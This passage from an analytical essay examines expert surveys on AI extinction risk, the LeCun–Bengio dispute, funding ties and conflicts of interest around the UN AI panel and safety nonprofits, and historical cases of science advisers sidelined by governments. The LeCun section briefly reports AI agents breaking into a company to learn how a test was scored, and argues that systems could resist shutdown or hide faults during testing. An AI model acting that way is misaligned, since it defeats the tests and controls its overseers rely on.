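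O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked a different question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and got a very different impression. They let researchers write down the one thing about AI that worried them most, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. A much more recent poll by the news site Cybernews had only 103 respondents, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly four in ten of them wanted to slow the most advanced systems, with a margin of error of plus or minus nine percentage points.

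| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six leading venues | Probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | The one thing that worries them most | Malicious use 11%, misuse 10%, misinformation 9%, existential risk 3% |
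| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI research | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | Very plausible 30%, somewhat plausible 33%, not at all 8% |

The first two results are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction possible decades from now and worry more about fraud this year. O'Donovan's team also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4 per cent, and some of those people may have had a catastrophe in mind. Still, half of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or something like it a chance of at least 10 per cent. If they held that belief firmly, far more researchers would probably name it as their main worry, so many of them probably hold it loosely.

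The two teams have also criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a related complaint, that asking about extinction promotes the idea. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that the London survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 per cent because they count everyone who began the questionnaire, whereas 4 per cent is the share of invited people whose answers they analysed. By the second measure, AI Impacts' own rate for 2024 is about 8 per cent, so both surveys leave out the opinions of more than nine in ten of the people invited.

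AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that worried people filled in its survey and others ignored it. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and people who said they had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same number as people who have studied it, the number may reflect little expertise.

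Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, the typical respondent gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues found a similar gap in the 2023 survey. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so answers 56 years apart suggest that respondents had no settled forecast.

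### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so outsiders cannot settle this dispute by comparing awards. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people want power because evolution gave them social drives, which engineers need not build into a machine. Engineers can give it goals and limits and improve these step by step, much as they made jet engines safe. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will determine what information people see.

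Bengio and others reply that even a system with no drive to dominate would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help it reach almost any goal. They also doubt that engineers can specify goals and limits adequately, because developers train today's models on examples instead of writing their aims into the code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a modest example. Nobody gave them the goal of gaining power, but they attacked the company to learn how a test was scored and get a better result. LeCun, who according to CNA blames such incidents mainly on engineering failures, can answer that better containment would have stopped them.

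The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers will be able to correct such failures as systems become more capable. Jet engines, LeCun's example, improved because investigators could study each crash and newer aircraft were no better at concealing their faults. His critics fear that an AI system could hide its faults during tests, or that the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

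The two sides also want different policies. If the main danger is that a few companies control AI, strict licensing may make it worse by keeping smaller developers out. If it is loss of control, open release may make dangerous models impossible to withdraw. Ministers choosing between these policies need to know about this disagreement, but a panel that reported only an average probability of catastrophe would leave it out.

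### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate. An insurer counts past cases, but AI has never wiped out a species. An astronomer estimates the chance of an asteroid strike from physical theory, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, which they argued a government has no particular reason to accept from a computer scientist.

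Past records are little help in deciding which forecasters to trust about very rare events, though a good record might justify more trust in other cases. Suppose that one forecaster gives each of ten unrelated disasters a chance of 1 in 100, another gives each 1 in 10,000, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 90 per cent chance of that result, and the second's imply 99.9 per cent. We could hardly tell from this who was better, although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

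Some people who use the numbers concede much of this. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable, but it defends the survey on two grounds. The survey shows that some people working in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. And a government deciding whether to regulate has to rely on guesses about the future anyway, so it may as well hear the guesses of people who know something about the technology.

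The first defence is sound. The second depends on what the government does with the guess. A chance of 2 per cent and a chance of 17 per cent would both justify research, testing and incident reports. Such estimates are much less useful for deciding whether to stop a technology that might also cure diseases, because that choice could depend on whether the risk is 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whatever the true risk is, such as better defences against misuse. Their opponents reply that these may come too late if the worst case is real. The dispute is partly about who should carry the burden of proof, which a better survey would not settle.

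### How to report a disagreement

A body whose members disagree can publish only what most of them accept. This gives officials a short text to quote and gives opponents no dissent to exploit. But the wording tends to get vaguer until enough members accept it, and readers cannot tell whether the minority was one person or nearly half. Critics make the same complaint about the UN panel's "broad consensus". If a dissenting member later speaks to a newspaper, the body may appear to have hidden something.

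An advisory body whose members disagree can publish the range of their estimates. This works well when everyone has answered the same precise question. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses fixed confidence terms for a similar purpose. People seem to accept this kind of uncertainty. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that trust fell only slightly when they added a numerical range to a statistic, and somewhat more when they expressed the uncertainty in words. But those ranges described uncertainty about facts such as unemployment, and open conflict between experts may damage trust more.

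People can also quote selectively from a range of estimates. A campaigner can accurately cite AI Impacts' mean of 18 per cent, while an opponent can accurately cite the quarter of researchers at 1 per cent or below. The definition of the outcome can mislead as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted either a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a million deaths as catastrophic. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, which sounds far worse than the AI Impacts result, but a reader cannot tell which kind of catastrophe they had in mind.

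That study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a Turing Award winner. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts still disagreed about what mattered most after three rounds. When they named their top three concerns, the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists. The method is slow for AI, as the experts finished in late 2025 and the results appeared in June 2026, when some of the evidence was out of date. As with any panel, the results also depend on whom the organisers invite.

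Setting out the minority's reasons beside the majority's is the most informative way to report disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does this on when governments will restrict the release of dangerous models. Forecasters who expected early restrictions took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that the danger had arrived. Those who expected late restrictions thought such restraint by companies would make governments feel less need to act. An official can weigh these arguments even without trusting either group's dates.

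Including dissenting views makes a report longer and risks giving two members as much space as the other 38. A body can reduce that risk by saying how many members hold each view. It cannot stop a lobbyist from quoting only the dissent, but the lobbyist could probably find a dissenting scientist without the report, as opponents of SB 1047 did in California.

An AI panel could also ask each camp which events in the next year or two would count against its view. LeCun's supporters might name break-ins that continue after companies adopt strict containment, and his critics might name several years of more capable agents that stay within their limits. Members would risk being wrong in public about something everyone could check, as Sagan did over Kuwait. But readers who cannot judge the arguments themselves could see which camp's expectations were holding up.

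## Who pays for these bodies, and how independent are they?

People who cannot judge a scientific dispute themselves often look at who pays the scientists. A tie to a funder or employer is a reason to compare a scientist's claims with those of people who do not have that tie, but it does not prove bias. A researcher at Google, for example, may be right about Google's models and may know more about them than anyone outside the company.

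In September 2026, a reporter asked Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the UN panel, about Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. She answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer benefits when people are calm about AI, but her answer can be explained without her job, because the panel's co-chairs, Ressa and Bengio, do not work for AI companies and also criticised the tone of the debate at the same event. Bengio said that experts still disagree about what they can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence.

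### Influence without instructions

A funder can shape a field without dictating any finding. Suppose ten teams apply to a foundation, five to study loss of control over AI and five to study biased hiring software. If the foundation pays only for the first five, everything they publish may be accurate, but anyone who later reviews the literature will find much more about loss of control. This affects the UN panel because its mandate is to assess existing research. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke similarly argues that companies' money steers AI research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society.

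Funders also influence who becomes an expert. A foundation that pays for fellowships and first jobs helps decide whom a government can appoint ten years later. Companies can also exert influence by letting some researchers study their models closely and refusing others. Researchers may also avoid a subject for fear of losing a grant or a job. This effect is the hardest to detect because there is no published record of the studies they chose not to do.

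### The nonprofits' donors

American charities must make their annual tax returns public but can usually withhold donors' names. Announcements by donors and recipients often give more detail about who paid, though they may count pledges as well as money received. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) and Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported LawZero's first donations. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published its own figures in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

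| Nonprofit | Year | Amount | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2021 | More than $660 million in cryptocurrency, at its value when given | Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum |
| LawZero | 2025 | About $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | Over $30 million in commitments | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Survival and Flourishing Fund and others |

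LawZero and FAR.AI share more donors than the donors' names suggest. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. If Tallinn, Coefficient Giving or Schmidt Sciences stopped funding AI safety, both nonprofits would have to replace a main donor. The Future of Life Institute also gave money to LawZero and paid for the Federation of American Scientists' project on AI, so one donor's money can support several bodies that look separate.

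Some of these donors have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences, and a Swiss nonprofit then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to the bulletin, the nonprofit gives grants for AI safety and also makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest.

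Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic its highest grade. Readers of the index should know about this connection, but there is some evidence against favouritism. Seven reviewers set the grades, and Anthropic's was only a C+. The institute has called for a ban on superintelligence that would stop much of Anthropic's work. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI failed the same index.

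Investors may also say that they have little power over the companies. A 2026 discussion with Tallinn covered investors' influence, which Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes as limited. Even if that is right, investors still have a conflict of interest, because they gain when a company's value rises.

### Did a few philanthropies build the field?

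*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that the field of AI safety is founded on ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. The paper argues that online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions strengthen one another. A student might find the subject on a forum, follow its career advice, win an essay prize and then take a job at a nonprofit with the same donors. People from this network carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

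This account of how the network grew is plausible, and the network it describes is close to what Haas called an epistemic community. The account does not show whether the network is right about AI, because a group that recruits through friends and donors can still identify a real danger.

The Citizens (2023), a British campaign group, said the Frontier AI Taskforce, which drove the agenda for the Bletchley Park summit, was "riddled with conflicts of interest" involving large technology companies and government. It counted several adherents of effective altruism among the taskforce's members. But counting adherents treats a belief like a financial tie. The climate panel's policy on conflicts of interest says that holding a view one does not stand to gain from is not a conflict. A body can still become one-sided if too many of its members share a view, and the way to fix that is to appoint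 people who disagree.

The philanthropies' main defence is that hardly anyone else was paying. Open Philanthropy has long said that it looks for problems other funders neglect, and a donor who finds one will dominate its funding at first. This defence has some merit, and governments have since begun to contribute. But the lack of other funders also meant that, for years, the philanthropies' critics had few potential sources of money.

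Critics also have to explain why so many of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey share some of the network's concerns. AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy. That funding could help explain why AI Impacts asked about extinction, but it does not explain the answers that well over a thousand researchers gave.

### One scientist with several roles

Government money can create conflicts too. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a critical commentary, examines Bengio's roles in Britain. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a no-bid £720,000 contract for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The main reason it gave was that he chaired the International AI Safety Report. Mila could provide staff to research and write the report under his direction. A peer later asked the government to publish its assessment of possible conflicts, and a minister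 replied that the law required only confirmation that officials had done one.

Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research programme with £27 million from government, industry and philanthropists. The programme funded 60 projects, including one that he leads at LawZero, with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. The government told the House of Lords that the board "has no role in individual grant selection", which answers the most serious suspicion, that he helped select his own project. The government did not answer when asked what interests board members had declared, or whether any had withdrawn from discussions. An adviser could also affect who gets money by helping to set a programme's priorities, but it is unclear whether this board could have done so, because the government announced it and opened the first call for proposals on the same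 day.

Kahl argues that each institution can check its own decision properly while nobody considers how the roles interact, but does not accuse Bengio of anything. The criticism is fair, because governments in this field keep appointing the same few people. A simple remedy is for each institution to ask how an expert's other posts bear on the job it is offering.

### The UN panel's money

The UN General Assembly gave its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", and encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions. The panel's secretariat therefore includes two people for fundraising and logistics. In the panel's preliminary report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says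 the panel could not have done its work without them.

The Omidyar money comes from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife, Pam. Few of the leading AI developers are based in the three governments' countries, since nearly all are American or Chinese. The small number of donors is a greater concern than who they are. If four donors gave equal amounts, the panel would lose a quarter of its donations when one left. Outsiders cannot tell how much the panel depends on each donor, because the list of donors gives no amounts. The resolution says voluntary contributions should be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that aim.

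The panel has some protection from its donors and from the UN. As UN experts on mission, its members promise not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. The people who help draft and edit the text answer to the panel on content, although the UN University employs them. But the UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had wanted to avoid this arrangement when they negotiated the resolution. The office has its own interest in the panel's success, because UN bodies compete for donations and for responsibility over AI.

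### The members' employers

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The panel's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI web page lists their posts:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
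- Silvio Savarese is Salesforce's chief scientist.

The panel's four industry members cannot outvote the other 36, and without them the panel would know less about the newest systems. But they might hesitate to agree to a sentence that would embarrass their employers, and other members may rely on them for facts about companies. Oweke notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

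Some panel members also have ties to governments and non-American companies. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. At the appointment vote, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for the government of Japan, a donor to the panel. Other members, including Román Orús of Multiverse Computing, have founded AI companies.

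The United States objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, Inquirer reports. Guterres answered that three UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the digital technology office, had reviewed the candidates independently. Their review may have been careful, but it came from inside the UN, and all three now have staff in the panel's secretariat.

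Governments made the disclosure rules stricter during negotiations. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". Another draft from the United Nations (2025) and the final resolution both made disclosure compulsory and required members to keep it up to date. But the resolution omits the words "potential and perceived" and does not require the UN to publish what members declare.

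### The critics and the UN's answer

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown it was independent. They asked for the amounts and conditions of donations, each member's declaration of interests, and an explanation of how the panel reaches conclusions when members disagree. They said these gaps were "not evidence of capture", and they did not question members' integrity.

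They also complained that the report gave more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to existing harms and inequality, an emphasis that matched the research of some of the panel's best-known members. This complaint is overstated, because the report's eight headline findings include unequal access to AI, the neglect of many languages, damage to shared facts and effects on human rights. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, also thinks the panel's claims to independence need more support, but worries that it is biased towards the rapid spread of AI in developing countries, which would make them depend more on large technology companies. Both complaints would be easier to judge if the panel published how it chose its topics.

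The critics have ties of their own, which they disclosed. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, the website that published both articles, has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors. Sharing a donor with the panel did not stop it from publishing the criticism.

The more serious accusation came on September 25 in Nafeez Ahmed's (2026) *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times. Ahmed claimed that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the paper exposed them. The account of the acknowledgement appears to come from Byline Times alone.

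Other sources document one such tie. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, whose donors include Tallinn and Schmidt's organisation. Tallinn and Schmidt both invested in Anthropic. Another LawZero donor, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. None of this shows that a donor influenced the panel's report, in which the panel says that safeguards are falling behind the companies' systems.

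The UN's acknowledgement may also be less significant than it seems, because the resolution requires members to disclose conflicts and the UN would therefore be expected to know of some. In its *FAQ*, the UN relies on these disclosures, and on members serving in a personal capacity, to keep the panel's advice impartial. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal (staying out of a discussion or decision). If so, the panel has better procedures than its critics feared, but outsiders have to trust the UN to apply them because they cannot tell who stayed out of which discussion.

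### What other bodies disclose

Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with three older institutions, including the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, and the World Health Organization, which convenes experts to advise on health.

| Body | What happens to experts' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | The agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database |
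| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Experts declare their interests in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them |
| UN panel on AI | Members must declare their interests to the UN, which has not published the individual forms |

Published forms let a journalist or a rival scientist notice something the expert left out, but they also expose private finances and may put off some good candidates. Confidential review avoids this, but the public has to trust the reviewers. The IPCC can perhaps ask for that trust because it has a standing committee and publishes the comments on its drafts. The UN panel is new, and many of its members work in an industry where fortunes depend on a few companies. Tucker and colleagues therefore want it to publish individual declarations, as the medicines agency does. That seems right, at least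 for members' jobs, shares and research grants.

### Evidence from the companies themselves

A panel whose members had no ties to AI companies would still depend on those companies for much of its evidence. Developers run many of the safety tests on their own models. They choose the tests, decide when to stop, and can leave out results that make a model look unsafe. They may also exaggerate what their models can do, because impressive scores attract customers and investors.

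Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns about developers assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. The second example is weaker because the best-known estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it relies on them for access to some models. A panel could make these differences clear by stating beside each important result who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it.

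The panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". Until they develop, a panel that refused all company evidence would have little to say about the newest models, so it is better to use that evidence and label it as coming from companies.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

Tucker and colleagues say that the panel could publish its methods, records of its discussions and its disagreements on its own authority. But changes to its funding and to how it manages conflicts of interest depend on governments and the UN. These remedies solve different problems, so a body that adopts only the easiest may change little.

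| Problem | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Readers do not know about a tie | Publish individual declarations and the amounts of donations | The tie remains |
| A member could favour an employer | Recusal | It works poorly when a whole report affects the employer |
| One donor could threaten to leave | Pooled money that donors cannot reserve for a purpose | The whole pool can still shrink |
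| The secretariat has its own policy aims | Separate it from the scientific work | The panel still needs staff |
| Developers choose which results to publish | Independent testing with guaranteed access | Testers need money, skills and legal rights |

Recusal suits the medicines agency because an expert with shares in one drug company can sit out the decision on that company's drug. A report on general-purpose AI covers the whole industry. Barral could leave a discussion of a particular Google model, but if she left every discussion that affected Google, she would have little reason to be on the panel. It is more practical to balance each chapter's writing team by including at least one author with no tie to the companies under discussion.

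Pooled funding would make it harder for a donor to pay for a favourite topic. The UN's regular budget is already a large pool, but the United States is its biggest contributor and voted against the panel's members. Funding the panel from that budget would make it less dependent on Germany, Japan, Spain and Omidyar, but more dependent on a government that opposes it. A separate fund with many medium-sized donors and multi-year commitments would be safer.

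Independent testing has a similar problem. If a company chooses and pays its tester, the tester may worry about losing the next contract. A government could instead charge all large developers a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign the testers itself. The companies would still pay, but a tester that reported a dangerous result would not be reporting on its own client.

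## How have scientific advisers been ignored, shut out or closed down?

Advisers can be ignored even when they have secure funding and no conflict of interest. The US government founded three of the five bodies in this section: the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the President's Science Advisory Committee and the Office of Technology Assessment. Computer scientists founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and a philosopher founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The government bodies had direct access to decision-makers, who could also stop listening to them or shut them down.

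### The hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission an advisory committee of nine scientists and engineers, appointed by the President. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and James Conant. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, other physicists urged the government to build a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", which would fuse heavy forms of hydrogen to release energy. Edward Teller had worked on the idea for years. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez came from Berkeley to lobby the commission and Congress, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, already agreed with them.

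The committee met from October 28 to 30, 1949. According to *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, the eight members present agreed that the country should not commit itself to an all-out effort to build the Super. They gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They opposed giving it high priority mostly because the theory was unfinished and the weapon would probably need large amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen made in reactors. On the separate question of whether anyone should build it, they were most concerned that it could be of unlimited size and that nobody could confine its use to military targets. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, even without a system of inspection.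 All eight thought that existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, and they recommended more work on tactical ones.

The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against the weapon. It is still unclear whether Oppenheimer told the others about the letter.

The commissioners split three to two against developing the Super at that time. The majority's most determined opponent in Congress was Brien McMahon, the senator who had worked with the atomic scientists in 1946. He told Truman in a 5,000-word letter that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, catastrophe was all but certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called that prospect "intolerable". McMahon also complained that the scientists had gone far beyond their competence by raising moral and political objections. That complaint was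 only partly fair, because the commission had asked them whether the country would use such a weapon and what its military worth would be.

The committee was then left out of the discussion. Truman referred the question to the Secretaries of State and Defense and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the committee's arguments. Lilienthal wanted Oppenheimer to see it, but Truman considered it confidential advice to him, so the scientists could not respond to it. They had also agreed not to discuss their report publicly without the commission's approval. Meanwhile, Harold Urey, who had campaigned with the atomic scientists, argued for the weapon in a speech in New York.

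On January 31 Lilienthal and the two secretaries spent less than ten minutes with Truman, who told them that the Soviet Union's behaviour left him no choice. He also blamed a senator for making a quiet review impossible by mentioning the weapon on television. Some committee members considered resigning, but Lilienthal asked them not to resign in a way that would look like a protest.

Truman did not simply ignore the committee. Most of the commissioners also opposed the Super that November, and Lilienthal later argued that nobody would have considered the fundamental issues if the commission had supported it then. Instead, the decision took three months. Truman's order was also milder than McMahon had wanted, since it directed the commission to continue the work and find out whether the weapon was feasible. But within a month, after news that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet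 Union, the Defense Secretary asked for an "all-out program".

Historians disagree about what the United States lost by rejecting the advice. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could safely have waited, because its atomic arsenal would have protected it even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The two views are compatible, since an offer might have failed without doing much harm, though Truman would have had to defend it to a Congress that had just learned of the Soviet atomic bomb.

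### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952, but he kept a security clearance as a consultant. In November 1953 William Borden, McMahon's former chief aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secrets, and the commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended his clearance. The commission's charges covered his left-wing friends and relatives, his conduct during the war and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

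A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on June 29, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. Henry Smyth, the dissenter, had also opposed the Super in 1949. The commission's lawyer had seen secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not, and the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. In 2022 the US Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been flawed.

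Many historians regard the hearing as revenge for Oppenheimer's advice. Others give more weight to real security concerns. He admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and some historians of espionage think he hid that he had once belonged to the Communist Party, though they do not think he was a spy. But officials already knew most of this when the commission cleared him in 1947. The main changes since then were his record on the hydrogen bomb and the people in charge, so the policy dispute better explains the timing.

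The government lost an experienced adviser, and other scientists learned that advice they had given in confidence could later count against them. The loyalty investigations of the 1940s had mostly threatened less prominent people. Scientists still advised the government after the hearing. In 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Rabi urged Eisenhower to appoint a full-time science adviser.

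### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Eisenhower did so that November, and he moved a committee of scientists, which Truman had set up in 1951, into the White House. As the President's Science Advisory Committee, it was most influential over the next few years, when it helped shape the new space agency and gave Eisenhower technical support for test ban talks. It could also embarrass an industry, as it did in 1963 by largely supporting Rachel Carson's warnings about pesticides.

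Advice from members of the President's Science Advisory Committee became less welcome under President Nixon. In 1969 three former White House science advisers testified in Congress against his plan for an anti-ballistic missile system. That year Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, also led a review of the government's supersonic airliner project. The review recommended ending federal support, and the White House kept it secret. Garwin testified against the aircraft in 1970, using public information, and Congress ended the funding in 1971.

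After his re-election in 1972, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and appointed no successors. In 1973 he abolished the White House science office and gave the adviser's duties to the head of the National Science Foundation, who already had a large agency to run.

Committee members generally saw this as punishment for public opposition. The other explanation is that the committee had already become marginal. Its relations with President Johnson had suffered over the Vietnam War, the Pentagon had its own experts, and Henry Kissinger controlled advice on national security. Nixon was also cutting the White House staff, but that explains the end of the science office better than the end of the committee, whose part-time members cost little and could have stayed if Nixon had valued their advice.

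The dispute was partly about whom a presidential adviser serves. Nixon's aides could reasonably expect confidential advice to stay confidential. But Garwin did not reveal the review, and if he had stayed silent, Congress would have heard mainly from people who wanted to build the airliner before voting on it. The closure left the White House without a science office during the oil crisis that began in October 1973. Congress created a new office by law in 1976, which made it harder for a later president to abolish. A comparable committee of outside scientists did not return until 1990.

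### The Office of Technology Assessment

The fight over the airliner also helped persuade Congress that it needed experts of its own. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The office published about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. It usually set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one, which makes it a good example of Pielke's Honest Broker.

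The office still drew controversy. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a background paper for it on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to guide national policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but independent reviewers supported it and the office refused.

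The office survived that dispute by more than a decade. Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own spending, won both houses in 1994. Critics said the office's reports took too long, repeated work available elsewhere and leaned towards Democrats. Some Republicans, including Representative Amo Houghton, defended the office, and the House voted to save a smaller version, but the final budget left it out. The office closed in September 1995.

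The journalist Chris Mooney, in *The Republican War on Science* (2005), treats the closure as part of a wider hostility to inconvenient expertise. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), puts more emphasis on the budget and the office's neutrality. The office was useful to many committees, but no party or large group of voters needed it enough to fight for it. Bimber's account fits the timing better, since the dispute over missile defence was long over. Hostility may still help explain why the new majority chose to close this office, which cost only about $22 million a year.

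Congress lost a staff that could spend a year or more on one technical question, just as the internet was becoming a major subject of legislation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, began doing some similar work in 2002 and set up a larger science team in 2019.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Opposition to Reagan's missile defence plan also became the best-known cause of a group of computer scientists. The group began in 1981, when Severo Ornstein, Laura Gould and others at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto started an email discussion about the risk of accidental nuclear war. It became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a membership association, and argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for the missile defence system.

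The argument was about the software, not the lasers or rockets. Estimates put it at around ten million lines of code. Programmers make large systems reliable mostly by letting people use them and correcting the errors that appear. A missile defence would have to work the first time, within minutes, against an enemy trying to confuse it in ways the programmers could only guess. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions without a nuclear war. David Parnas, a prominent software engineer, reached the same conclusion while serving on a Pentagon panel that paid him $1,000 a day. He resigned in 1985 and published his reasons.

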